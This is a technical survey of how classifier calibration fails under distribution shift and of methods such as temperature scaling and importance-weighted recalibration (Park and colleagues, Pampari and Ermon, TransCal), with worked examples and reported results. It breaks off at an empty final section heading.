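# Calibration under distribution shift: methods that need unlabelled shifted data in advance, and methods that work at deployment

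## Calibration, and how it was found to fail on shifted data (to 2019)

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a chest X-ray "healthy" or "diseased". Neural network classifiers also give each class a probability, which people use to decide what to do next. A hospital might accept the classifier's label when its probability is close to 100% and send the other X-rays to a radiologist. How well this works depends on how accurate the probabilities are. Calibration is how closely the probabilities a classifier gives its predictions match the share of those predictions that are right. Of the predictions that a calibrated classifier makes with 80% probability, about 80% are right.

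Calibration is fairly easy to achieve when the inputs a classifier receives in use resemble those on which developers built and checked it. It commonly fails when the inputs change, for example because of a new scanner, a different country, or fog. Such a change is called a distribution shift, where the distribution is which inputs and labels occur and how often. Correct labels for the new inputs are usually missing, since an expert would have to supply them, but the inputs are often easy to collect, and many methods for repairing calibration use them. Some of these methods need a collection of the new inputs before the classifier goes into use, while others use only the inputs that arrive once it is running.

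### Measuring calibration

The probability that a classifier gives to the class it predicts is its confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, defined perfect calibration as follows. Write Ŷ for the predicted class, Y for the true class and P̂ for the confidence. The classifier is perfectly calibrated if

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

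The probability on the left is taken over a joint distribution of inputs and labels. Calibration is therefore a property of a network and a population of cases together, and a network with fixed weights can be calibrated for one population and badly miscalibrated for another.

No finite data set allows an exact check of the equation, because hardly any two predictions share the same confidence. Researchers usually sort the predictions into bins by confidence (fifteen bins of equal width is a common choice) and compare the average confidence in each bin with its accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. The plot follows the diagonal if the classifier is calibrated, falls below it where the classifier is overconfident, and rises above it where the classifier is underconfident. The diagram does not show how many predictions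 each bin holds, so a large gap from the diagonal may involve only a handful of cases.

The expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number by weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (predictions in the bin ÷ all predictions) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|.

A classifier makes a hundred predictions. Sixty have confidence 0.9, and 48 of those are right, so the accuracy is 0.80 and the gap is 0.10. The other forty have confidence 0.6, and 22 are right, so the accuracy is 0.55 and the gap is 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, which some papers write as 8%. Subtracting the overall accuracy (0.70) from the average confidence (0.78) gives the same figure here because the classifier is overconfident in both bins. When one bin is overconfident and the other underconfident, the gaps offset each other in the overall figure but not in the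 ECE. If 26 of the forty had been right, for example, the ECE would still be 0.08, but the overall gap would be 0.04.

ECE depends on how one chooses the bins, and with fixed bins it can be substantially biased, as *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) points out. It can also be low for uninformative predictions. If 70% of patients are healthy, a program that answers "healthy" with confidence 0.7 for every patient has an ECE of zero but is useless for diagnosis. For this reason many studies also report the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others), averaged over the cases. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that giving the true probabilities achieves the best expected score. But it also depends on accuracy, so a bad Brier score does not by itself indicate bad calibration.

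### Temperature scaling

In 2005 Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana had found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. Guo and colleagues found that this no longer held. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, an older five-layer network had an ECE of 4.85%, while a much more accurate 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 16.53%, with confidence well above accuracy. Calibration tended to be worse in deeper and wider networks, and in those trained with batch normalisation (rescaling the signals inside the network during training) or with little weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Guo and colleagues offered a plausible explanation, though they did not claim to have shown causes. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood, a loss that falls as the network puts more probability on the correct class. Once a large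 network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still reduce the loss by pushing the probabilities closer to 1. In one run on CIFAR-100, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the log-likelihood on the test data got worse.

Their remedy, temperature scaling, is a post-hoc calibration method, meaning that it is applied to a network that has already been trained. The network computes a score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a single positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax. With two classes, one logit is enough, and a logit of 2 gives a confidence of 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. With T = 2, the logit becomes 1 and the confidence falls to 0.73. Temperatures above 1 lower confidence and temperatures below 1 raise it. Dividing by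 a positive number doesn't change the order of the logits, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. Temperature scaling is a simpler form of Platt scaling, a 1999 method that fits a slope and an offset. Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of the one-parameter version for calibration.

Temperature scaling worked surprisingly well for a method that fits a single number. It reduced the ECE of the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in a thousand classes, it reduced the ECE of a 152-layer ResNet from 5.48% to 1.86%. Finding the best temperature took a fraction of a second. More flexible corrections mostly did no better on the image data. Matrix scaling, which fits a full linear map of the logits, has so many parameters that it overfits the calibration examples. On CIFAR-100 it left the 110-layer ResNet with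 an ECE of 25.49%, worse than with no correction.

Temperature scaling requires labels because it chooses T to minimise the negative log-likelihood on held-out examples (5,000 images for CIFAR-100, 25,000 for ImageNet), and that loss can't be computed without the correct answers. The held-out examples must also resemble the data the classifier will be used on. Guo and colleagues state the assumption that the training, validation and test sets come from the same distribution.

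Suppose a two-class network produces a logit of 2 for every prediction, so its confidence is always 0.88. If 73% of its predictions on the held-out examples are right, the fitted temperature is 2. If the network still produces a logit of 2 every time on shifted data, but only 60% of its predictions are right, the correct temperature is about 4.9. The logits are identical in both cases, so the change in accuracy cannot be detected from them. Finding the new temperature requires either labels from the shifted data or an assumption about how the new cases differ from the old. Researchers have the labels of their test sets, and sometimes fit the temperature on shifted test data to find the best result attainable. This oracle calibration is only a benchmark, because the practical problem is to calibrate without those labels.

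### Covariate shift and label shift

Most of the assumptions take one of two forms. The first is covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. Suppose a classifier of photographs gives confidence 0.8 to every picture, and is right on 85% of sharp pictures and 55% of blurred ones. The training data has five sharp pictures for every blurred one, so overall accuracy is (5 × 0.85 + 0.55) ÷ 6 = 0.80 and calibration is perfect. If the camera is then mounted on a moving vehicle and the proportions reverse, accuracy falls to (0.85 + 5 × 0.55) ÷ 6 = 0.60 while confidence stays at 0.8. The relation between pictures and labels is unchanged, but the classifier was calibrated only on average over the original mixture. If its confidence had matched its accuracy on sharp and blurred pictures separately, it would have stayed calibrated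 when the proportions changed.

Under label shift, conversely, the frequencies of the classes change while the inputs within each class look the same as before. Suppose some pattern on an X-ray is four times as common in diseased lungs as in healthy ones. In a specialist clinic where half the patients are ill, a patient with the pattern has the disease with probability 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.80. In a screening programme where one person in ten is ill, the probability is 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.9), about 0.31. A classifier that gave the right probabilities in the clinic would therefore be badly overconfident about patients with the pattern in the screening programme.

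Real shifts are seldom of one type. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) uses eight image tasks with naturally occurring shifts. In four of them, class frequencies change along with something else, such as the scanner, the patient population or the place. The relation between input and label may also change, for instance when doctors revise the definition of a disease, and then neither assumption holds.

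### Four moments at which the shifted inputs can come in

Developers train a classifier on labelled examples, called the source data. The target data are unlabelled inputs from the setting where people will use the classifier. Suppose a second hospital, with different scanners, wants to use the X-ray classifier trained at the first. A calibration method can use the second hospital's images at any of four moments, and most of the differences between methods invented since 2020 follow from the choice of moment.

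Developers can use unlabelled images from the second hospital as early as training. The hospital sends a few thousand in advance, and the developers train the network on them together with the labelled images from the first hospital. This is called unsupervised domain adaptation. It is usually meant to improve accuracy, and researchers found in 2020 that it can worsen calibration on the target data even as it raises accuracy there.

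Developers may instead leave the network unchanged and use the images during post-hoc calibration, when they fit a temperature or a similar correction. Because the images have no labels, developers can only use them indirectly, for example to decide how much weight to give each labelled source example in the fit. This avoids retraining, but the second hospital must still collect its images before the first patient there gets a prediction.

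A method can also wait until prediction time and work on a batch of inputs. For example, if two hundred of the day's X-rays arrive together, it can use the whole batch to adjust the network or its confidence before predicting on those same X-rays. Changing a deployed network using the inputs it has to classify is called test-time adaptation. Nobody needs to have foreseen the new scanners, but the batch has to be large and varied enough to represent the shifted data. A batch that happens to contain only sick patients may cause a wrong adjustment.

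In the hardest setting, the X-rays arrive one at a time, the method must make a prediction for each immediately, and the source of the images may change again next week. What the method infers from the first hundred patients can help only later ones. There are also no labels to show that an earlier adjustment was a mistake, so errors can build up.

The original form of temperature scaling does not use target inputs at any of these moments, and neither does any method in the first large test of calibration under shift.

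### The benchmark of 2019

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on unshifted data, tuned them in the usual way, and then scored their accuracy and predicted probabilities on increasingly shifted test data. They used the labels of the shifted data only for scoring.

The team, at Google and DeepMind, compared seven ways of getting probabilities out of a network. The baseline was the plain softmax output. The second method was temperature scaling, fitted on unshifted validation data. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of the network at prediction time and averages the outputs of many runs (128 for the photographs). A deep ensemble averages the outputs of several networks, here ten, trained separately from different random starting weights. Stochastic variational inference fits a range of plausible values for each weight,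 rather than the single value fitted in ordinary training. The last two methods apply dropout and variational inference only to the network's final layer, so they need less computation.

The main image tests used a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet. To shift the data, Ovadia and colleagues applied 16 kinds of corruption that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich had published, such as blur, each at five intensities, which made 80 shifted versions of each test set. A smaller test used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, which they rotated or slid sideways by increasing amounts. They also ran tests on newsgroup posts, bacterial DNA and Criteo, a record of 37 million online advertisements used to predict clicks. For Criteo, they imitated the turnover of advertising data by replacing each categorical entry with a random one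 at a set probability.

For three of the data sets, they published the median and the lower and upper quartiles of the ECE over all shifted versions. The table gives these figures for the four most instructive methods.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Criteo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.057 / 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.057 / 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.041 / 0.097 / 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 / 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.031 / 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.055 / 0.113 / 0.149 |
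| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 / 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.017 / 0.043 / 0.109 | 0.043 / 0.085 / 0.116 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.031 / 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.022 / 0.032 / 0.053 | 0.044 / 0.100 / 0.141 |

Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the corruption grew, whatever the method. Temperature scaling did well on the mildest corruptions but became less effective as the corruption grew. Its ECE was 0.18 or more on a quarter of the shifted versions of CIFAR-10, whereas Guo and colleagues had used it to bring a deeper ResNet's ECE down to 0.0083 on the clean test set. It was still better than no correction on both sets of photographs, although people sometimes cite these results as if they showed temperature scaling to be useless under shift. The method fits a single temperature to correct overconfidence on clean pictures, but corrupted pictures need a higher temperature, which the procedure has no way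 to find.

On the advertising data, temperature scaling had a higher ECE than the plain network at all three quartiles, and its Brier score was also worse. On the rotated and shifted digits, nearly every method except the plain network had a better Brier score under shift than temperature scaling.

Ensembles performed best on the photographs, and their lead grew as the corruption became stronger. On ImageNet, their upper-quartile ECE was 0.053, against 0.129 for temperature scaling. The usual explanation is that networks trained from different starting points agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones, so their averaged output is less certain on the unfamiliar ones. Ovadia and colleagues tested another explanation, that ten networks simply have more capacity than one. They doubled the number of filters in single networks and found no better calibration at medium and strong shift.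 Five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble, but they still need five times as much storage and computation as one.

The ranking did not hold on every dataset. Variational inference did best on the digits, but the team had trouble getting it to work on larger problems and reported no result for it on ImageNet. On the advertising data, dropout had the lowest median ECE, and the ensemble's ECE was no better than the plain network's. The ensemble had the best Brier score at most levels of shift, but dropout overtook it once more than 60% of the entries were random. The DNA test mixed ten kinds of bacteria that the network had learned with sixty that it had not. Ensembles again did best, but fewer than 65% of the predictions they made with a confidence of 0.9 or more were right.

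Most of the study's shifts are artificial, such as blur added by a computer. This is a limitation, because findings on synthetic corruptions do not always hold for natural shifts, as Roschewitz and colleagues note. Unlike natural data, the corrupted sets contain the same pictures and labels at every intensity, so the fall in calibration can only come from the corruption. The evidence is strong that good calibration on the clean test set did not usually carry over to the shifted data, whether photographs, digits or advertising records.

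### Newer networks

The networks of 2019 were small by later standards, and most of their successors are pretrained on far larger collections of images or text. Calibration is still a problem, but the errors have changed. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older image networks with three published in 2022 and 2023 (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) on ImageNet and 97 shifted versions of it. On the clean images, the newer networks were underconfident. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older vision transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a higher ECE (0.094 against 0.038). Shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which partly offsets a network's initial underconfidence. On ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs collected by ImageNet's original method, the ECE of the newer networks fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of the older ones rose by 0.016 to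 0.051.

It would be unwise to rely on this underconfidence, which offsets the effect of a shift only by luck. Temperature scaling on clean data removes the underconfidence (it cut ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016), and the offset is lost with it. For EVA at the two strongest levels of corruption, temperature scaling raised the ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 above that of the uncorrected network. The benefit also disappeared on a different task. When Hekler and colleagues retrained ConvNeXt and BEiT on photographs of skin lesions and corrupted those, calibration error rose along with classification error, as it had in older networks.

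Satellite images give a starker result. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) froze the weights of 16 image encoders, nearly all of them pretrained, and trained a simple classifier on top of each. On the two data sets where every encoder received the same colour images, the average ECE on clear pictures was 0.023 for encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial images and 0.024 for those pretrained on everyday photographs. Under simulated cloud of severity 3, it rose to 0.44 and 0.25. The specialised pretraining was therefore associated with the larger error under cloud, although one might have expected it to help. Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles corrected the problem, and the ensemble result contrasts with that of 2019. The ensembles probably failed because their members shared a frozen encoder and differed only in the part on top of it, so their predictions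 could vary less. Replacing the simple classifier with a Gaussian process roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images.

Calibration error varies considerably with the network and the shift. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models and found that classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated on naturally shifted data than classifiers trained from scratch. They traced the advantage to pretraining rather than model size. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports ECE values above 55% for uncorrected ImageNet classifiers on sketches of the same kinds of object.

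There is less evidence for language models, but it is consistent with these results. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested corrections on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. One correction, based on the probabilities the model assigns to the words it produces, had a low ECE on data like those used to fit it. But when fitted on one kind of mathematics problem and applied to another, it did worse than the uncorrected word probabilities.

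## 2020: reweighting labelled data to match an unlabelled target set

In 2020 three research teams began using unlabelled target inputs in post-hoc calibration. They compared the target inputs with the source inputs to see which kinds had become more or less common, and weighted the labelled source examples accordingly when they fitted the temperature. For example, a blurred photograph, rare in the source but common in the target, might get a weight of 5, and a sharp one a weight of 0.2. This technique, called importance weighting, was already a familiar way to make classifiers more accurate on shifted data, but its use in calibration was new.

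### Why weighting works under covariate shift

To fit a temperature for the target, one needs the average loss on the target, which can't be computed directly without labels. Under covariate shift, a weighted average over the source has the same value. Write p(x) for how common an input x is in the source, q(x) for how common it is in the target, and ℓ(x, y) for the loss on input x with label y. The average loss on the target is a sum over all inputs and labels:

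target loss = Σ q(x) × P(y | x) × ℓ(x, y)

Multiplying and dividing each term by p(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

target loss = Σ p(x) × P(y | x) × [q(x) ÷ p(x)] × ℓ(x, y)

The second line is an average over the source, with each example's loss multiplied by the density ratio w(x) = q(x) ÷ p(x). The source examples have labels, so the density ratio is the only unknown.

The derivation assumes covariate shift, meaning that P(y | x) is the same for source and target. Otherwise the weight would also have to include the ratio of target to source P(y | x), which we can't estimate from unlabelled inputs. The identity also holds only for losses computed on single examples, such as the negative log-likelihood or the squared error behind the Brier score. ECE compares averages over a bin, so a weighted ECE needs the weights inside each bin, in both the accuracy and the average confidence.

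Suppose a two-class classifier gives every picture a confidence of 0.9, but is right on 90% of easy pictures and 50% of hard ones. Easy pictures make up 80% of the source and 20% of the target, so accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82 on the source and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58 on the target. The density ratio is 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25 for easy pictures and 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 for hard ones. Weighting the source pictures by these ratios gives an accuracy of 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.58, which matches the target accuracy without using target labels. Ordinary temperature scaling would lower the confidence from 0.9 to 0.82, with a temperature of about 1.45, while the weighted fit lowers it to 0.58, with a temperature of about 6.8.

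The classifier is now calibrated on the target as a whole, but it still gives easy and hard pictures the same confidence. Changing the temperature can't give them different confidences, because their logits are equal.

Weighting also makes the fit noisier. The 200 hard pictures in a sample of 1,000 carry 80% of the total weight, so the result depends mostly on them. A common way to measure this effect is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 1,000² ÷ (800 × 0.25² + 200 × 4²), or about 308, so the 1,000 weighted examples are roughly as informative as 308 unweighted ones. The effective sample size falls quickly as the shift grows. If only 1% of the source pictures were hard, each hard one would need a weight of 80, and the effective sample size would be about 16.

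Importance weighting requires the target to lie within the support of the source, so every kind of input in the target must also occur in the source. If the source had no hard pictures, the density ratio for them would be infinite and there would be no source examples to apply it to. If a fifth of the target were night photographs and the source had only daytime ones, we could not use the weighted source examples to estimate how often the classifier is right at night.

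### Estimating the weights

In practice nobody knows p(x) or q(x), and estimating either for images is very hard. The ratio is easier, because one can get it from a domain discriminator, a classifier trained to tell source inputs from target inputs. The discriminator needs no class labels, since everyone knows which pile each input came from. Train it on equal numbers of both, and let g(x) be the probability that x comes from the source. By Bayes' theorem, the best possible discriminator gives

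g(x) = p(x) ÷ [p(x) + q(x)] = 1 ÷ [1 + w(x)], and so w(x) = [1 − g(x)] ÷ g(x).

In the example, four out of five easy pictures come from the source, so g is 0.8 and the weight is 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. For hard pictures, g is 0.2 and the weight is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. If the source and target sets differ in size, the weight is also multiplied by the number of source inputs divided by the number of target inputs.

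Small errors in g matter most where the weights are largest. If the discriminator gives hard pictures a g of 0.1 instead of 0.2, their weight rises from 4 to 9. The same error on easy pictures, 0.7 instead of 0.8, raises their weight only from 0.25 to 0.43. The discriminator also has to be calibrated, because the formula uses its probabilities directly.

A discriminator trained on raw images can use an irrelevant difference, such as a slight tint from one camera, to tell the source from the target almost perfectly. Nearly every source image then gets a weight close to zero. All three teams therefore trained the discriminator on features, the numbers that a late layer of the network computes from an image. Features leave out much of the irrelevant detail, so the source and the target overlap more.

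### Park and colleagues: an error bound and mixed results

How much harm can an imperfect discriminator do? Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, derived an upper bound. Leaving out some detail, it is

squared calibration error on the target ≤ weighted squared error on the source + (1 + U)⁴ × excess error of the discriminator.

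U is the largest value the density ratio can take. The excess error is the discriminator's average squared error minus that of the best possible discriminator. The fourth power comes from converting the probability g into the weight w. This conversion divides the error in g by both the true g and the estimated g, each of which can be as small as 1 ÷ (1 + U). It can therefore magnify the error by (1 + U)² and the squared error by (1 + U)⁴.

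With U = 10, the factor is 11⁴, or 14,641. If the discriminator's probabilities are typically off by 0.01, its excess error is 0.0001 and the last term is 1.46. The proof already assumes that the squared error is at most 1, so the bound adds no information. Reducing the term to 0.01 would require probabilities accurate to about 0.0008. The bound describes the worst case, and real errors may have a much smaller effect, but it gives no assurance unless the source and target are very close.

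Park and colleagues trained the discriminator first, then chose the temperature that minimised the weighted squared error, rather than minimising the whole bound at once. Their theorem gives each source example a weight of w + ½ instead of w, because of an inequality used in the proof. If the weights are used as written, the extra ½ pulls the result towards the source. In the example of easy and hard pictures, the weights become 0.75 and 4.5, and the fitted confidence is 0.66 instead of 0.58, even with a perfect discriminator.

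To keep the density ratio small, they added a layer to the network and trained it adversarially, so that a classifier can still predict the label from the layer's features but a discriminator can't distinguish the source from the target. They borrowed this technique from unsupervised domain adaptation, where it is standard, and present it as a heuristic. It can fail without the discriminator detecting it. If the learned features no longer separate easy pictures from hard ones, the source and the target look identical, every weight is 1, and the fitted confidence is 0.82, although the target accuracy is still 0.58. Matching the features keeps the weights small, but it doesn't ensure that examples with the same features are equally likely to be classified correctly.

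The tests used small networks with one hidden layer. MNIST and USPS contain handwritten digits, and SVHN contains photographed house numbers. The other data sets come from Office-31, a collection of pictures of 31 kinds of office object from Amazon's website, a DSLR camera and a webcam. The table gives classification error and ECE on the target in per cent, with the ECE of the corrected networks averaged over ten runs.

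| Source → target | Classification error | No correction | Temperature scaling | Weighting alone | Weighting and learned features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| USPS → MNIST | 47.4 | 42.4 | 36.9 | 7.7 | 10.6 |
| MNIST → USPS | 22.5 | 21.3 | 12.2 | 15.9 | 10.9 |
| SVHN → MNIST | 34.1 | 33.9 | 28.6 | 26.1 | 21.6 |
| MNIST → SVHN | 70.4 | 60.0 | 10.3 | 25.5 | 8.6 |
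| DSLR → Amazon | 70.1 | 35.1 | 66.2 | 65.9 | 21.3 |

Weighting's best result was on the transfer from USPS to MNIST, where it cut the ECE from 36.9% to 7.7%. Adding learned features made that result slightly worse. The method did almost no harm when there was no shift.

On the transfer from MNIST to SVHN, weighting alone gave more than twice the ECE of plain temperature scaling. SVHN's photographed house numbers look little like MNIST's handwritten digits, so most source examples received weights near zero and the fit depended on a few. Park and colleagues retrained the discriminator ten times and found that the weights of these few examples varied greatly between runs. The standard deviation of the ECE was 9.0 percentage points for weighting alone and 5.6 for the full method. The full method's ECE was 1.7 points lower than that of temperature scaling, a difference well within that spread.

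The transfer from DSLR to Amazon fails for a different reason. Temperature scaling nearly doubled the ECE there, raising the average confidence from about 65% to about 96% while accuracy was only 30%. The calibration set had 74 DSLR images, and the network probably classified nearly all of them correctly, so increasing confidence fit the source best. Weighting can't correct this, because if every source prediction is right, the weighted accuracy is 100% whatever the weights are. Importance weighting can only predict errors on the target if the classifier makes similar errors on the source. The improvement to 21.3% came almost entirely from the learned features, which gave 21.4% without weighting.

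### True weights and estimated weights

Some of these failures come from poor estimates of the weights, and others from weighting itself. Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, separated these causes by testing the method first with exact weights and then with weights from a discriminator. They applied the weights to temperature scaling and to multiclass Platt scaling, which has more parameters.

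The experiments with exact weights used two-class tasks built from CIFAR-10, with different class proportions in the source and target. In one task the ratio of the two classes was 1 to 4 in the source and 4 to 1 in the target, so source examples of the first class got a weight of 4 and those of the second 0.25. Temperature scaling on the unweighted source gave an ECE of 0.124 on the target. Weighting reduced it to 0.030, compared with 0.027 for oracle calibration. For another pair of classes, the unweighted, weighted and oracle ECEs were 0.144, 0.030 and 0.029. Weighting helped little when the class proportions hardly changed.

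A change in class proportions is label shift, although Pampari and Ermon present it as covariate shift. The two coincide if every picture's class is unambiguous, because P(y | x) then stays at 0 or 1 whatever the proportions, and the density ratio for a picture equals the frequency ratio for its class. This is roughly true of clear photographs but not of ambiguous ones. The weights in this test also came from the source labels and the known proportions, so the experiment is good evidence that weighting works when the weights are right, but it does not test whether a discriminator can estimate them. As Pampari and Ermon added more random noise to the exact weights, calibration got steadily worse and could end up worse than with no correction.

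Estimated weights did much less well. Pampari and Ermon tried them on 20 transfers between real data sets: six within Office-31, two between MNIST and USPS, and twelve within Office-Home, a set of pictures of 65 kinds of object in four styles (art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs). They trained the Office-Home and digit classifiers with CDAN, an adversarial method of unsupervised domain adaptation. Averaged over the twelve Office-Home transfers, the uncorrected networks had an ECE of 0.103. The corrected ones had these averages:

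| Correction | Unweighted source | Source with estimated weights | Target labels (oracle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.134 | 0.088 | 0.063 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.036 |

Weighting lowered the ECE of Platt scaling in 18 of the 20 transfers, left it unchanged in one and raised it in one. For temperature scaling, it lowered the ECE in 11 and raised it in 9, which is hardly better than chance. Platt scaling probably benefits more because its many parameters let it fit the source more closely. But unweighted Platt scaling left the Office-Home networks worse calibrated than no recalibration did, so part of the benefit of weighting came from undoing damage done by the fit.

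Weighting made Platt scaling worse on only one transfer, from Amazon to DSLR. The ECE was 0.038 without correction, 0.082 after unweighted Platt scaling and 0.125 after weighted Platt scaling. Pampari and Ermon suggest that the discriminator overfitted because Amazon has far more images than DSLR, or that the calibration set was too small. The size of the sets mattered, because even Platt scaling fitted on labelled DSLR images gave 0.105, much worse than no correction. For temperature scaling, weighting raised the ECE from 0.045 to 0.081 on the transfer from Amazon to the webcam pictures.

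Weighting also produced some large gains, such as from MNIST to USPS, where weighted Platt scaling had an ECE of 0.077, compared with 0.258 for the unweighted version and 0.206 for the uncorrected network. But a user without target labels could not tell in advance whether a new task would turn out like this one or like Amazon to DSLR.

### TransCal

Wang, Long and colleagues (2020) found in *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* that domain adaptation can worsen calibration while it raises accuracy. On Office-Home, they compared a network trained only on the source with networks trained by successively better adaptation methods. ECE on the target rose along with accuracy. A plausible explanation is that adaptation makes target features resemble source features, on which the network is very confident. Confidence on the target then approaches its level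 on the source, while accuracy recovers only partly. However, this is a correlation across methods and does not establish that every gain in accuracy must worsen calibration.

Their remedy, TransCal, also fits one temperature on weighted source examples. It minimises an estimate of the target ECE, whereas Park and colleagues minimised the squared error, which mixes calibration with accuracy. TransCal also raises the weights to a power and corrects the estimate for noise.

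TransCal raises each estimated weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. The weights are unchanged when λ = 1 and all become 1 when λ = 0. Values in between shrink the large weights most. For a transfer in which the largest weight was roughly 300, TransCal selected λ = 0.53, which reduced that weight to about 20. Earlier work on importance weighting used a similar exponent, but researchers had to set it by hand. TransCal chooses λ and the temperature together to minimize the estimated calibration error.

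TransCal corrects for noise with control variates, a standard way to reduce the variance of an estimated average. The method uses a second quantity that is correlated with the one being averaged and whose true average is known. If the second quantity's sample average is too high, the first estimate is probably off as well, and one can subtract an amount proportional to that error. The density ratio can serve as the second quantity because its true average over the source is exactly 1. TransCal then applies another correction of the same kind, based on the share of source predictions that are right, which equals the average confidence if the classifier is calibrated on the source.

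Neither average is exactly what TransCal assumes. With λ = 0.5, the weights in the example of easy and hard pictures become 0.5 and 2, so their average is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8 instead of 1. The classifier is also rarely perfectly calibrated on the source. The corrections can therefore bias the estimate up or down as well as reduce its variance.

The next table gives average ECE on nine Office-Home transfers, for networks trained with CDAN.

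| Method | Average ECE (%) |
|---|---|
| No correction | 26.8 |
| Temperature scaling on the source | 16.8 |
| Method of Park and colleagues | 19.8 |
| TransCal without control variates | 18.6 |
| TransCal without the exponent | 14.5 |
| TransCal | 13.5 |
| Oracle calibration | 6.2 |

TransCal reduced the error by about a fifth relative to ordinary temperature scaling, but its error was still more than twice that of oracle calibration. The method of Park and colleagues did worse than temperature scaling. TransCal's lead was larger with two other adaptation methods. With one of them, MCD, it cut the ECE from 23.2% to 7.8% on VisDA, a transfer from computer-generated to real pictures. On text, over twelve transfers between Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances, TransCal's average ECE was 5.9%, compared with 9.2% for temperature scaling and 2.2% for oracle calibration.

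These figures depend a good deal on how the networks were trained. Pampari and Ermon used the same adaptation method and type of network on the same nine transfers, but their uncorrected networks had an average ECE of 10.6%, not 26.8%. A calibration method can show a larger improvement when the uncorrected networks are more overconfident.

### Does the exponent reduce bias?

Wang and colleagues present the exponent as a way to reduce bias, meaning the gap between the estimated and true calibration error on the target. Their argument starts from a bound like that of Park and colleagues, with a factor of (M + 1)⁴, where M is the largest possible weight. They shrink the weights because a smaller M makes the bound smaller. But M is the upper limit on the true density ratio, which depends only on the source and the target, so shrinking the estimated weights does not change M. Shrinking brings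 the estimates closer to the true ratio if the discriminator has exaggerated the large weights, but adds error if it has estimated them correctly.

A user without target labels can't tell which is the case, and TransCal chooses the exponent λ by minimising the estimated calibration error. In the example of the easy and hard pictures, setting the control variates aside, the weighted accuracy is 0.58 with the true weights (λ = 1), 0.70 with λ = 0.5 and 0.82 with λ = 0. For each value of λ, some temperature makes the confidence equal to the weighted accuracy, so the lowest estimated error is always zero. The true calibration error on the target is then 0, 0.12 and 0.24 respectively, but the minimisation can't identify the correct exponent because all three estimates are the same. In real data, where confidences are spread over many bins, it selects the weighting that lets a single temperature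 fit best, which need not be the one that best represents the target. Choosing λ this way is sure to lower the estimated error, but it may increase or reduce the bias.

The exponent may help modestly, but on Office-Home with CDAN the control variates contributed much more. Adding the exponent to the control variates lowered the average ECE from 14.5% to 13.5%, improving six transfers and worsening three. Without control variates, the exponent gave 18.6%, worse than ordinary temperature scaling. With MDD, another adaptation method, however, TransCal without control variates beat temperature scaling on all five transfers tested.

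The first reviewer made a similar objection in the reviews that NeurIPS (2020) published with the paper, questioning whether the error that Wang and colleagues analysed was a bias at all. If the estimated weights are right on average and differ from the true ones only through random sampling, the error is variance. The reviewer added that limiting the weights may itself introduce bias, even if it reduces the overall error, but was satisfied with the authors' reply and recommended acceptance.

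The fourth reviewer objected that TransCal calibrates only the confidence of the predicted class, when some users need reliable probabilities for every class. The reviewer also asked whether a strong calibration method fitted on the source might beat a weak one transferred to the target, and remained unsure, as a practitioner, whether to use TransCal. In the paper, TransCal does better than vector and matrix scaling, which have more parameters than temperature scaling, but the reviewer considered the comparison unfair because neither had been given the regularisation known to prevent overfitting. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer endorsed the paper but urged the authors to address the concerns about the experiments and the narrow setting.

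### An independent comparison

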